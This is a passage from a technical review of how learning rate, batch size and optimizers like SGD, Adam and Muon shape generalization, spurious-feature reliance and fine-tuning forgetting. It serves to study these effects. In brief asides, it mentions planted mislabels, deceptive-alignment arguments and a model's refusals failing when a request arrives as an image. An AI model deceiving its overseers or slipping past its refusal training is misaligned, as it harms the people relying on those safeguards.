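The learning rate also affects which training examples the network learns first. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) measured this by tracking small groups of examples. The researchers trained a network to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 images and copied it when it reached the edge of stability. One copy kept its learning rate of 0.01, while the other continued at half that rate and so left the edge for a while. Both copies started with the same weights, so any later difference came from the learning rate. The comparison also accounted for smaller steps taking longer to cover the same distance.

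With squared loss, the copy at the edge made faster progress on typical images with the wrong label and on correctly labeled images that the experimenters had altered to lie far from the rest of their class. The copy with the lower rate made faster progress on ordinary images and on ambiguous ones near the boundary between the classes. A group benefits from the edge if its gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature and does not fade. When the experimenters moved the altered images equally far in random directions, their gradients no longer lined up and the advantage largely vanished. With cross-entropy loss, the gradients of the altered images faded as the network became confident about them, so only the mislabeled images still benefited.

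If this held for larger models, a high learning rate could speed up the memorization of wrong labels, including deliberately planted ones. But the effect weakened as the number of classes grew, and a language model has tens of thousands of classes, one for each token in its vocabulary. The two copies also ended up with similar losses when the learning rate was cut well after the network had reached the edge.

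In tests on new images from a harder task, telling cats from dogs, the copy at the edge resisted adversarial attacks on ambiguous images better than the other copy did. The other copy did better when the experimenters moved the altered images much further from the rest, so that the altered images dominated the steepest direction. These results come from a single random seed, and Kwag and colleagues call them preliminary. At most they suggest that a high learning rate can help or hurt the same safety property, depending on what else is in the training data.

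### Mini-batches lower the sharpness further

Nacson and colleagues proved that SGD approaches the same solution at any batch size for linear models on separable data. But in neural networks at realistic learning rates, batch size affects which minimizers are stable.

SGD can diverge from a minimum that is stable for full-batch gradient descent at the same learning rate. Suppose two training examples have losses ½x² and (9/2)x². Their average has a curvature of 5, so with a learning rate of η = 0.28, each full-batch step multiplies the error by −0.4 and training converges quickly. SGD with one example at a time multiplies the error by 0.72 for the first example and by −1.52 for the second. A pass through both makes the error about 9% larger, so SGD diverges.

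Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose a measure that takes this into account, called Batch Sharpness:

E[gᵀHg] / E[‖g‖²]

Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian of one mini-batch's loss, and E is the average over mini-batches. In the example with two losses, Batch Sharpness is (1³ + 9³)/(1² + 9²) ≈ 8.9, which is above the limit of 2/0.28 ≈ 7.1 although the ordinary sharpness is only 5. In image networks trained by SGD, Batch Sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there at every batch size tested. The ordinary sharpness settled below 2/η, and it settled lower with smaller batches. Adding random noise to full-batch gradients did not reproduce this, even when the noise had the same covariance as SGD's, because a mini-batch has its own curvature as well as its own gradient.

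The order of settings also matters. When Andreyev and Beneventano lowered the learning rate partway through training, the sharpness rose again but stopped below the level it reaches when the lower rate is used from the start. Two runs that finish with identical settings can therefore reach different solutions. Language-model training usually raises the learning rate at the start and lowers it later, so a guarantee would have to cover the whole schedule, not just the final learning rate. The experiments cover only image classification with plain SGD, although earlier work found a comparable edge of stability for full-batch Adam. The solution Adam reaches also depends on the batch size for other reasons.

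### Does flatness predict generalization?

Many researchers believe that flat minimizers do better on new data. The intuition is that the loss on new data has a slightly different shape from the training loss, and a small shift raises the loss only a little around a flat minimizer. Networks trained with small batches usually generalize better than those trained with full batches, and they end at flatter minimizers. Training methods designed to find flat regions have performed well on a range of tasks.

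But sharpness alone cannot determine generalization. In the model f(x) = abx, sharpness ranges from 2 to infinity over solutions that compute the same function. Similarly, for the classifier in the max-margin example with the single training matrix A, doubling the gradient descent solution's weights changes no predicted class, but it raises the score on A from 5 to 10 and makes the loss about 146 times flatter.

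Defenders of flatness can answer that such cases are artificial, and that among the networks training actually produces, the flatter ones may still generalize better. The evidence for this is mixed. Matveev and colleagues report that Kaur and others found little correlation between sharpness and generalization, and that in various other cases sharper minimizers generalized better. Andriushchenko and others found that generalization correlates with training settings such as the learning rate. A high learning rate lowers the sharpness but also changes the solution in other ways, so flatness could accompany good generalization without causing it. In some matrix problems, for instance, the flattest solutions are close to low-norm solutions, which are known to generalize well. Cohen and colleagues claim no connection between sharpness and generalization.

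Kwag and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because limiting the sharpness helps whichever group of examples dominates the steepest direction, so its effect on test performance varies from dataset to dataset. This explanation fits their own experiments, but nobody has yet tested it on the studies that disagree.

Even a reliable correlation between flatness and average test error would be of limited use for safety. In the model with coefficients c₁ and c₂, the flattest perfect fit is (0, 15), which gives the largest possible output on (0, 1). That solution could be the best or the worst, depending on what the safety property is.

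### Which results for gradient flow still hold?

A large learning rate favors some minimizers over others only if they differ in sharpness. In most cases, results for tiny steps still hold at a large learning rate if the minimizers are equally sharp and fail if they are not.

| Result for tiny steps | At a realistic learning rate |
|---|---|
| Linear model, squared loss: training ends at the perfect fit nearest the start | Holds whenever training converges |
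| Very wide networks train almost like linear models | Roughly holds below the stability limit |
| Linear classifier, separable data: gradient descent approaches the Euclidean max-margin direction | Holds once the loss is low enough for stable steps |
| Diagonal networks starting from small weights reach a low-norm solution | Roughly holds at low rates, can fail at high ones |
| The difference u² − v² stays constant | Fails at any finite rate |
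| Homogeneous networks: Adam and Muon approach KKT points | Not proven |

**Linear models.** The loss ½(2w₁ + w₂ − 15)² from the first section has a sharpness of 5 everywhere. Gradient descent from zero converges to (6, 3) for every learning rate below 0.4 and diverges above it, so a guarantee proved for gradient flow covers every run that converges. Very wide networks behave similarly. Cohen and colleagues found less progressive sharpening in wider networks, and in the limit of infinite width the Hessian hardly changes during training. In networks of ordinary width, sharpness can rise several hundredfold, so the guarantee need not cover every run that converges.

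When a classifier is trained with logistic or cross-entropy loss, the curvature of the loss shrinks as the scores grow. For a linear classifier on separable data, any fixed learning rate therefore becomes stable once the scores are high enough. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues holds for any starting weights, so it applies from that point on, and an unstable early phase does not change the final direction of the weights. The sharpness of neural networks trained with cross-entropy loss also typically drops at the end of training. But time spent at the edge of stability could determine which KKT point the network approaches, and Gronich and Vardi's theorem does not cover this.

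The low-norm result for diagonal networks fails because the low-norm solution can be too sharp to be stable, as it was at a learning rate of 0.02 in the example above. A bound on sharpness replaces it. If gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η converges, then from almost every starting point it converges to a point with sharpness at most 2/η. This bound holds for a wide class of losses and doesn't require small steps, but it is useful for safety only if someone can show that all minimizers that satisfy it have the safety property.

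Some researchers are trying to replace gradient flow with a theory that includes the learning rate from the start. *Understanding Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (Arora, Li and Panigrahi, 2022) proves that, for certain losses and update rules, gradient descent at the edge of stability keeps moving predictably along the surface of minimizers, even without noise. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) describes training by three continuous equations, for the centre, direction and size of the oscillation. The centre moves according to the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation, and the learning rate enters only through the limit 2/η. In experiments, the equations closely tracked full-batch gradient descent, including its loss spikes. Marion derives them informally and leaves open exactly when they apply, so they can help predict the effect of changing the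 learning rate but cannot yet replace gradient flow in a proof.

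## Do the differences show in behaviour on new data?

Small networks trained with different optimizers can behave very differently on new data even when they fit the same training data. No optimizer does best on every dataset. Networks trained with gradient descent tend to rely on the strongest features in their training data, while those trained with Muon rely on strong and weak features more evenly. The better choice between the two depends on whether the feature that engineers want the network to use is strong.

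In an early demonstration, *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained image networks to reproduce their input, using one picture of a handwritten 7 as the only training example. A network can fit this example by copying whatever it receives or by drawing a 7 every time. They trained the same convolutional network with SGD, Adagrad, RMSprop, Adam and Adamax, and each optimizer found a different global minimizer. The networks produced visibly different images when given other digits, pictures of clothes and geometric patterns. Some of the adaptive optimizers needed a smaller learning rate, so the researchers also ran SGD at those rates for comparison.

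The results are pictures without scores, so it is hard to compare the optimizer's effect with that of other choices. Depth certainly mattered a lot, since networks with up to five layers roughly learned to copy their input, while one with 20 layers drew the 7 whatever it received. When Zhang and colleagues trained on 60,000 digits, even the 20-layer network learned to copy. Fully connected networks also copied new digits well, but they still failed on patterns that looked nothing like digits. More data therefore removed the differences between these architectures on inputs similar to the training data but not on very different ones, and many safety guarantees concern unusual inputs.

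### Strong features first, or all at once

Gradient descent often has a simplicity bias, meaning that it learns simpler or more dominant structure in the data first. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, use a network with two linear layers to explain why Muon lacks this bias:

f(x) = VUx

U and V are weight matrices, and training uses the squared loss. If the input features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the best value for the product VU is the matrix of correlations between outputs and inputs. The singular value decomposition of this matrix splits the task into components. Each component links one input direction to one output direction, with a strength given by its singular value s.

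Let σ(t) be the amount of a component that the network has learned by time t. Under gradient flow,

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

The factor σ appears because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights. If both layers start near zero, both gradients are tiny, and σ grows exponentially at a rate of 2s. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

σ(t) = s / (1 + (s/σ₀ − 1) e^(−2st))

where σ₀ is the starting value. It reaches half of s at t = ln(s/σ₀ − 1)/(2s). With σ₀ = 0.01, a component of strength 4 is half learned at about t = 0.75, and a component of strength 1 at about t = 2.3. When the network has learned 99% of the strong component, it has learned only about 12% of the weak one. Between the two, the weights pass close to a saddle point, where the gradient is nearly zero although the loss could still fall, so progress stalls for a while.

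Under spectral descent (exact Muon without momentum), every unfinished component of each layer grows at the same constant rate, because orthogonalization makes the gradient's singular values equal. Since σ is a product of two layers,

σ(t) = min(t², s)

if the weights start at essentially zero. The components of strength 4 and 1 finish at t = 2 and t = 1. The weak component finishes first, when the network has learned only a quarter of the strong one. (The times are not comparable between the two methods, because gradient flow's speed depends on the size of the gradient, but the order in which the components finish is.)

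The simplicity bias also depends on the starting weights. With σ₀ = 0.1 instead of 0.01, gradient flow has half learned one component by about t = 0.46 and the other by about t = 1.1, so the gap shrinks. With σ₀ = 0.5, the weak component is already half learned before training begins. Larger starting weights could therefore remove much of the bias even if the optimizer is still gradient descent.

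Adam is harder to analyse this way because it treats each weight separately and so doesn't preserve the components. But Dragutinović and colleagues point out that sign descent behaves exactly like spectral descent when the weight matrices are diagonal, which suggests that Adam also loses the simplicity bias.

In this linear model, gradient descent and spectral descent end at the same product VU, so their behaviour differs only if training stops early. The order of learning can have a lasting effect only when the network has more than one way to fit the data.

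### Learning a shared rule or memorizing cases

The routing task provides such a choice. It is a toy version of a model that handles several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. There are seven input domains and seven output domains, and each input domain represents the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of vectors. The network has to map each number to an output vector that is the same for all domains. Each input domain has its own encoder matrix, each output domain has its own decoder matrix, and all domains share a hidden 64 × 64 matrix between the encoder and decoder.

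Dragutinović and colleagues trained the network on 14 of the 49 possible pairs of domains, connecting each input domain to two output domains. The network can fit these pairs by translating every input into a common code, which also gives correct answers on the other 35. It can instead memorize each pair separately, because its hidden matrix is large enough.

The networks trained with SGD and spectral descent both fitted the training pairs almost perfectly, but only the SGD network gave the correct outputs on the unseen pairs. Its hidden matrix had a rank of about 4, matching the four numbers in the task, while the spectral descent network's hidden matrix used many more directions.

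Earlier work by Saxe and others on similar networks explains SGD's success. A pathway shared by many domain pairs receives gradients from all of them, while a separate pathway receives gradients from only one pair. Under gradient descent, the shared pathway grows exponentially faster and fits the data before the separate pathways have developed, leaving little gradient to develop them. Orthogonalization removes the shared pathway's advantage, so the solution training reaches depends on other factors, such as the random starting weights.

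If large models worked like this, a safety behaviour trained on some combinations of input and output might extend to untrained combinations under one optimizer but not another. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request in text but comply when the same request arrives as an image. However, the routing experiment used spectral descent rather than Muon, with small random batches and no momentum. The earlier examples with linear classifiers showed that momentum can change the solution that orthogonalized steps reach with small batches, so the full Muon algorithm might do better.

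A second experiment did use the full algorithm. The researchers trained a small transformer to continue sequences that go round a circle of eight numbers in fixed skips. With a skip of 3, for example, a sequence might begin 1, 4, 7, 2. They trained it on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on a skip of −2. A network that had learned that skips can go backwards as well as forwards should handle this. The network trained with SGD predicted these sequences nearly as well as those with a skip of 2, but the networks trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW did poorly.

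The networks also differed in how they used their two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens to use. SGD's network relied mostly on one head, while Muon's used both more equally. This fits the paper's theory of a simplified transformer, in which gradient flow learns one head at a time and spectral descent learns all of them together, so related skips can end up in separate heads.

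Introducing the skips gradually did not help Muon, and neither did increasing its weight decay to 0.1 or 0.2. AdamW did learn the unseen skip when the researchers switched on the weights gradually, head by head, which supports the idea that the order of learning matters, although its success varied a lot with the learning rate. But SGD's advantage disappeared when they made the setup more like a language model. With cross-entropy loss, layer normalization or the usual feed-forward layers, neither optimizer appeared to learn the shared rule.

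### The spurious pixel

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. To see how optimizers handle such features, Dragutinović and colleagues added a single bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so a network could classify every training image correctly from the digit's shape, the pixel's position, or both. They trained a small convolutional network on these images and tested it on digits without the pixel and on conflicting images, which showed one digit but had the pixel in another digit's position.

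With a pixel intensity of 1, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on the ordinary digits than Muon. For much of training, SGD's network did about as well without the pixel as with it, whereas Muon's network started to depend on the pixel earlier. At the end of training, SGD's network followed the digit more often than the pixel on images where the two conflicted, while Muon's network did the opposite. SGD's preference remained stable when the researchers extended training from 10 passes through the data to 100.

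As the pixel became brighter, the order eventually reversed and Muon had the higher peak accuracy on ordinary digits. When only 95% or 90% of the training images had the pixel, all the optimizers had almost perfect peak accuracy on ordinary digits. But on the conflicting images, SGD again did better with a faint pixel and lost its lead as the pixel became brighter.

Both networks had learned both features. A linear classifier could read either the digit or the pixel from the last hidden layer with perfect accuracy, even on conflicting images. The choice of optimizer affected how much the network's output relied on each feature. Both networks would therefore have passed a test that only checks whether a network has learned the right concept.

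The linear theory explains the early part of these runs better than the end. The researchers model how much a network relies on feature i as

σᵢ × min(1/sᵢ, 1/(σ₁ + σ₂))

where the first term keeps the result below 100% and the second makes the two features compete. For the components of strength 4 and 1, gradient flow relies 97% on the strong one when it has almost finished learning it. Spectral descent at t = 1 relies 50% on the weak component and 25% on the strong one. But both methods finish at 80% and 20%, so the theory doesn't predict that Muon's final network would prefer the weaker feature. The researchers call the growth of singular values a good mental model for what happens in the real network, and the measured curves do have similar shapes, but this is far from a proof.

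In this experiment, SGD's simplicity bias favoured whatever was dominant in the data. It preferred the shape of a digit to a single pixel as long as the pixel was faint, though most people would consider the pixel the simpler feature. The deceptive alignment arguments that assume a simplicity bias are about how short or compact an algorithm is, so we cannot infer directly from these results whether Muon makes deception more or less likely.

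### Where learning evenly helps

Muon's even learning can also be an advantage. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) studies imbalanced data, in which some classes or combinations of features are much rarer than others. In the paper's main linear model, each class has its own component, and common classes have stronger components.

In one example from Vasudeva and colleagues, three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. When gradient descent has half learned the weights for the most common class, it has learned only about 30% of the weights for the rarest, while spectral descent has learned about 65% of them. The researchers prove that if the rarest class is rare enough, spectral descent has a lower loss on it than gradient flow from the start of training until spectral descent has fitted the class, and that the gap grows at least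 in proportion to time. They prove the same against a version of gradient flow with normalized steps, so the advantage doesn't come merely from taking bigger steps. All the methods eventually reach the same solution in this model.

They also trained networks on coloured digits, with each digit in its usual colour in 99% of the training images. All the methods classified digits in their usual colour almost perfectly. On digits in the other colour, Muon did better than normalized gradient descent with momentum and sign descent with momentum, especially early in training. The researchers found that the strongest of the images' main components corresponded to colour, while weaker ones contained the shapes of the digits.

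In another dataset, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The photograph always determined the label, and the digit matched it 95% of the time. Muon was more accurate than SGD throughout training on the worst-performing combination of digit and photograph. To test whether SGD's network had learned features that distinguish cars from trucks but wasn't using them, the researchers retrained only its last layer on balanced data. It still did much worse than the networks trained with Muon and Adam, so its hidden layers had not learned those features well. This is a more serious failure than the one with the pixel, where both features were available in the last hidden layer.

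### Which feature is dominant?

These results are compatible because the dominant feature differed between the datasets. In the coloured digits, the spurious feature (colour) was dominant, so gradient descent's tendency to rely on dominant features hurt it. With a faint pixel, the intended feature (the digit) was dominant, so the same tendency helped. Making the pixel brighter made it the dominant feature, and the tendency hurt again.

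A linear classifier with a single diagonal training matrix can show both cases. The first and second diagonal entries are the strengths of the intended and spurious features, respectively, and the label is +1. As in the earlier diagonal example, gradient descent learns weights proportional to the entries, while exact Muon learns equal weights. Two new inputs have diagonals (2, −3) and (3, −2), so the spurious feature has the wrong sign in both. The correct class is still +1, so a positive score is right.

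| Training strengths (intended, spurious) | Method | Weights, up to scale | Score on (2, −3) | Score on (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | Exact Muon | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | Gradient descent | (1, 2) | −4 | −1 |
| (1, 2) | Exact Muon | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 |

Gradient descent gets both inputs right when the intended feature is dominant and both wrong when the spurious feature is dominant, while Muon gets one right in either case. More generally, if the intended and spurious features have training strengths a and b, gradient descent classifies a new input correctly as long as the reversed spurious feature is less than a/b times as strong as the intended one in that input. For Muon the limit is always 1. The ranking of the two optimizers therefore changes at a = b, at least in this example.

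Muon's usual approximate orthogonalization can even favour the weaker feature on diagonal data. This might partly explain why Muon's final network followed the pixel more often than the digit, but that is speculative.

Neither gradient descent nor Muon is safer in general. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and most of the harmful requests in its training data contain certain alarming words. If the words are the dominant feature, gradient descent is more likely than Muon to produce a model that relies on them and misses harmful requests that are phrased politely. If the harmful intent is dominant, Muon is more likely to produce a model that gives the words too much weight. Engineers usually don't know which case they are in. An optimizer-relative guarantee would need a premise about the data as well as the optimizer, and new data could make that premise false even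 if the training algorithm stayed the same.

If engineers know which groups are rare, they can address the problem more directly by giving those groups more weight in the loss. Vasudeva and colleagues found that this reweighting balances learning more strongly than Muon does. But Muon needs no information about the groups.

### Could tuning or early stopping explain the gaps?

Muon often lowers the loss faster than SGD, so models trained with each for the same number of steps may be at different stages of learning. An optimizer can also look worse because the experimenters chose its learning rate badly. These explanations are more plausible for some experiments than for others.

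In the spurious-pixel experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues tried several learning rates for each optimizer and kept the best. They also compared peak accuracies, so Muon's lower accuracy was not merely the result of training past the peak. But finding the peak requires test images without the pixel. Engineers who didn't know the pixel was spurious would have no reason to collect such images, and might stop training at a much worse point. Other settings may also have contributed to the difference, since the researchers report a weight decay of 0.1 for the weights that Muon trained and mention none for SGD.

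The comparison on the circle of numbers is less convincing. SGD did not learn the task until the researchers gave the first layer a learning rate five times that of the second. Muon used a single learning rate and its default momentum, so some of the difference could come from the extra tuning of SGD.

Early stopping matters more to the results on imbalanced data. In the linear model, it accounts for the whole difference, because the optimizers eventually reach the same solution. On the images that combined digits and vehicles, Muon's lead over Adam was largest early in training, and Adam eventually caught up, although SGD did not. Companies stop pretraining long before the loss reaches its minimum, so the order of learning can affect a deployed model even if longer training would remove the differences between optimizers.

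In two further tests by Vasudeva and colleagues, tuning doesn't easily explain Muon's advantage over SGD, because they searched extensively for good settings for every optimizer. They also averaged over several random seeds. They fine-tuned one pretrained network to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the spurious feature, and another to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, with words such as "not" as the spurious feature. Average accuracy was similar for all the optimizers, but Muon beat SGD on the worst-performing group in both tasks. Adam was about as good as Muon on the photographs after enough training, and better on the sentences.

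### From small networks to large ones

Dragutinović and colleagues' experiments each took minutes on a single graphics processor, and they acknowledge that their work doesn't answer questions about Muon at larger scale. Their tasks deliberately leave some cases out of the training data, such as the unseen domain pairs. They argue that the training data of large language models may have similar gaps. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish that a large model trained on far more varied data would fail in the same way.

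At a somewhat larger scale, the evidence favours Muon. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of image network (11 and 22 million weights) on ImageNet and language models (124 and 354 million weights) on web text. They tuned each optimizer by the same procedure and gave each the same training budget. Muon's image networks were more accurate on corrupted images than those trained with SGD or Adam, and its language models predicted corrupted text better than Adam's. Muon's networks also adapted better to new tasks.

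These results are consistent with the pixel experiment. Corrupting an image makes its features harder to detect but doesn't make any of them suggest the wrong class, so a network can handle corrupted images well and still rely on a spurious feature. The two papers also interpret similar measurements in opposite ways. Ruan and colleagues found that Muon's networks spread information over more directions in their hidden layers, and took this as a sign of richer features. In the routing task, Dragutinović and colleagues took a hidden matrix that used many directions as a sign of memorization. Both interpretations could be right, since extra features help with a new task that needs them but are unnecessary when one shared rule can solve the task. The number of directions alone is therefore a poor indicator of whether a network will behave safely.

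The largest of these language models is still about 4,500 times smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A more basic obstacle to applying the small experiments to language models is that they mostly compare Muon with SGD. Ruan and colleagues left SGD out of their language experiments because it doesn't train such models effectively, and Dragutinović and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with SGD. The realistic choice is between Adam and Muon. Adam also seems to lack the simplicity bias, and it did worse than SGD with the faint pixel and failed on the unseen skip. Switching a language model from AdamW to Muon would therefore probably change its behaviour less than the comparisons with SGD suggest.

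Some difference between Adam and Muon remains, however. When Vasudeva and colleagues trained small transformers on simple children's stories, Muon learned to predict both frequent and rare words faster than Adam. If the same happens in large models, a model trained with Muon may know more about rare topics when pretraining stops. This could include dangerous knowledge the developers hoped the model would not pick up, as well as knowledge of unusual situations in which they want it to behave well.

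## What carries over from pretraining to fine-tuning?

A fine-tuned model keeps much of what it learned in pretraining, but how much depends on the optimizer in each stage, the amount of pretraining data and the new task. Models pretrained with Adam learn more and forget less when they are also fine-tuned with Adam. The evidence conflicts for models pretrained with Muon. Of two models, the one with the lower loss after pretraining can be worse after fine-tuning. All of this evidence is about loss and general knowledge, not safety.

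### Fine-tuning learns a correction

Many of the results in earlier sections assume that training starts from zero or small random weights. They don't apply directly to fine-tuning, which starts from trained weights and uses different data and often a different optimizer.

For linear models, there is a simple way to translate such theorems. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, write the fine-tuned weights as W = W₀ + Δ, where W₀ is the pretrained matrix and Δ the correction. For a new input z with correct answer b, the loss becomes

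½‖Wz − b‖² = ½‖Δz − r₀‖², with r₀ = b − W₀z.

Here r₀ is the pretrained model's error on the new example. Fine-tuning from W₀ is the same problem as learning the correction Δ from zero, so the optimizer's implicit bias applies to the correction instead of the final weights. Sign descent, a stand-in for Adam, finds a correction whose largest entry is as small as possible, while exact Muon finds one with the smallest spectral norm.

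In the first section's two-weight model, fine-tuning by gradient descent added a correction of (4, 2) to the pretrained weights, which raised the output on (0, 1) from 5 to 7. Muon adds the same correction. Sign descent instead adds (10/3, 10/3), which raises the output to about 8.3, so it forgets more. But if the old input had been (1, 0), sign descent would have forgotten less, changing the output by about 3.3 compared with 4 under Muon.

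In this linear model, the choice of pretraining optimizer doesn't change which fine-tuning optimizer causes less forgetting, because W₀ matters only through r₀, which scales both corrections equally. The model therefore can't explain why using the same optimizer for both stages would help. In a deep network, however, pretraining also determines the inputs each layer receives from earlier layers, so the choice of pretraining optimizer could matter.

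### Does it help to use the same optimizer twice?

Qu and colleagues pretrained two 561-million-weight language models on about 11 billion tokens of web text, one with Muon and one with Adam. They fine-tuned each model with both optimizers on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each combination, they tried many learning rates and averaged the results over three random seeds. The table shows the best perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on held-out text, so lower is better. The last two rows use LoRA, a restricted form of fine-tuning explained below.

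| Fine-tuning method | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 14.38 | 15.13 |
| Adam, all weights | 14.84 | 14.95 |
| Muon, LoRA | 14.44 | 15.23 |
| Adam, LoRA | 14.72 | 15.18 |

When all the weights were trained, fine-tuning with the same optimizer as in pretraining worked better for both models. Switching optimizers left perplexity 0.46 higher for the Muon-pretrained model and 0.18 higher for the Adam-pretrained one. Both differences are small compared with the drop of about 6 that fine-tuning produced in each case. The 0.46 may be an underestimate, because Muon did best on that model at the highest learning rate tested.

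Qu and colleagues attribute the penalty to the different implicit biases of Adam and Muon. Matrices pretrained with Muon spread their strength over more directions than those pretrained with Adam. They argue that a mismatched optimizer disrupts existing knowledge because its changes to the weights don't fit this structure. The best learning rates support this, since each optimizer worked best with weaker updates on the model pretrained with the other. Adam's best rate was 0.03 on the Adam-pretrained model and 0.009 on the Muon-pretrained one, while Muon's was 0.9 on the Muon-pretrained model and 0.5 on the Adam-pretrained one.

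A more direct test of forgetting used Llama 2-7B, a public model with 7 billion weights that Meta pretrained with Adam. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model's average score on five commonsense benchmarks fell from 63.5% to 56.8% with Adam and to 55.4% with Muon. The model also learned less mathematics with Muon, solving 57.4% of a set of school problems compared with 61.7% with Adam. Muon, the mismatched optimizer, did worse on both measures, but most of the forgetting also happened with Adam. The gap in learning shrank to about one point when the model was fine-tuned on programming and disappeared when it was fine-tuned on general instructions.

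Comparing optimizers at a single learning rate can be misleading, because smaller steps reduce forgetting with any optimizer. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, therefore compared the whole tradeoff between learning and forgetting. They fine-tuned at many learning rates, saved intermediate versions of the model, and recorded each version's loss on the new task and on pretraining text. The best combinations of the two losses form a frontier that shows the least forgetting for each amount of learning.

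One study pretrained GPT-2-small once with AdamW and once with Muon, then fine-tuned each model on mathematics, programming and instruction-following. Fine-tuning with the same optimizer used in pretraining gave a better tradeoff between learning the new task and forgetting what the model already knew than switching to the other. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more. AdamW also gave a better tradeoff than Muon on Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with AdamW.

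### Why a mismatch might cause forgetting

Liu and colleagues relate forgetting to the inputs that each layer receives. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, then its output for an input x from pretraining text changes by ΔWx. Pretraining leaves the gradient of the pretraining loss close to zero, so fine-tuning affects that loss mainly through its curvature. With some further approximations, forgetting is proportional to the average of ‖ΔWx‖² over pretraining inputs.

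If no entry of Adam's correction exceeds c in absolute value, the correction changes each output by at most c times the sum of the absolute entries of the input x. If Muon's correction has a spectral norm of c, it changes the whole output vector by at most c times the Euclidean length of x. For example, two inputs can both have 100 entries and length 1. The first has a single nonzero entry, so its absolute entries sum to 1. The second has 0.1 in every entry, so its entries sum to 10. Adam's correction can change an output ten times as much on the second input as on the first, while the limit for Muon is the same on both.

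Liu and colleagues found that layers received sparser inputs in networks pretrained with AdamW than in networks pretrained with Muon. Adam's corrections should therefore do less damage in the AdamW-pretrained networks. They formalize this idea by proving that, for a given amount of learning, an optimizer matched to pretraining keeps forgetting within a constant factor of the minimum possible. That factor could be larger than the differences in the experiments. The theorem also assumes that pretraining shapes the inputs very strongly, which they concede may be slightly too strong an assumption.

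### Can LoRA remove the penalty?

Qu and colleagues propose limiting how much fine-tuning can change the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this by freezing W₀ and training only a correction of the form

Δ = αBA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a fixed scale. The rank r is often as low as 8, although the full matrix may have thousands of rows and columns. In a linear model where A is also fixed, they prove that the mismatched optimizer's B is at most r times larger than necessary in Adam's norm, and at most √r times larger in Muon's. With r = 1, both optimizers find the same correction.

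In the experiment on Wikipedia text, LoRA reduced the mismatch penalty by 39% for the Muon-pretrained model and 78% for the Adam-pretrained one. But both LoRA runs on the Adam-pretrained model did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with the mismatched optimizer. For Llama on school mathematics, LoRA narrowed the gap between Adam and Muon from 4.3 points to 0.1, partly because Muon improved and partly because Adam got worse.

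Liu and colleagues found that LoRA had a worse tradeoff between learning and forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning with the matching optimizer. For every LoRA version of GPT-2, an ordinarily fine-tuned version had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Lowering the learning rate in ordinary fine-tuning also reduces forgetting, but a comparison that uses only the best learning rate for the new task misses this and makes LoRA seem to forget less.

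These findings are compatible. LoRA can help an engineer who has to fine-tune an Adam-pretrained model with Muon, but an engineer who can choose the optimizer would probably do better with Adam and a lower learning rate.

The LoRA results also show that the size of a change to the weights is a poor guide to forgetting. When Llama was fine-tuned on mathematics with LoRA, Muon rotated the weights less from their original direction than Adam did, but the model trained with Muon scored lower on the commonsense benchmarks (56.9%, compared with 57.7% for Adam).

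### More pretraining data reverses Muon's advantage

In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) ask which pretraining optimizer gives the better model to fine-tune, whereas the question so far has been which optimizer to use for fine-tuning. They did nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models with 30 million to 600 million weights, pretrained on 150 million to 154 billion tokens.

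For each model size and amount of data, one study selected the AdamW model and the Muon model with the lowest pretraining loss. It fine-tuned each on four datasets (two of mathematics, one of instructions and one of music) and compared their learning-forgetting frontiers.

Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW. With little pretraining data, its models also had a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting after fine-tuning. With enough data, the AdamW models learned more and forgot less. The table shows the smallest tested amount of pretraining data, in tokens per weight, at which AdamW overtook Muon.

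| Model size | Alpaca (instructions) | GSM8K (mathematics) | MusicPile (music) | StackMathQA (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 million | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300 million | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600 million | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

A common recommendation for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computation is to train on 20 tokens per weight. The smallest models had to be trained on far more tokens per weight than this before AdamW overtook Muon, but the largest did not.

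When measured in total tokens, the crossover shows no consistent trend with model size. Across all four datasets, it lay between about 2 and 19 billion tokens, while model size varied twentyfold. On StackMathQA, it came at 9.6 billion tokens for the smallest model and 6 billion for the largest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was pretrained with Muon on 33 trillion tokens, far more than any of these crossovers. But it is also more than 2,000 times larger than the largest model in the table, so we can't assume that the pattern continues.

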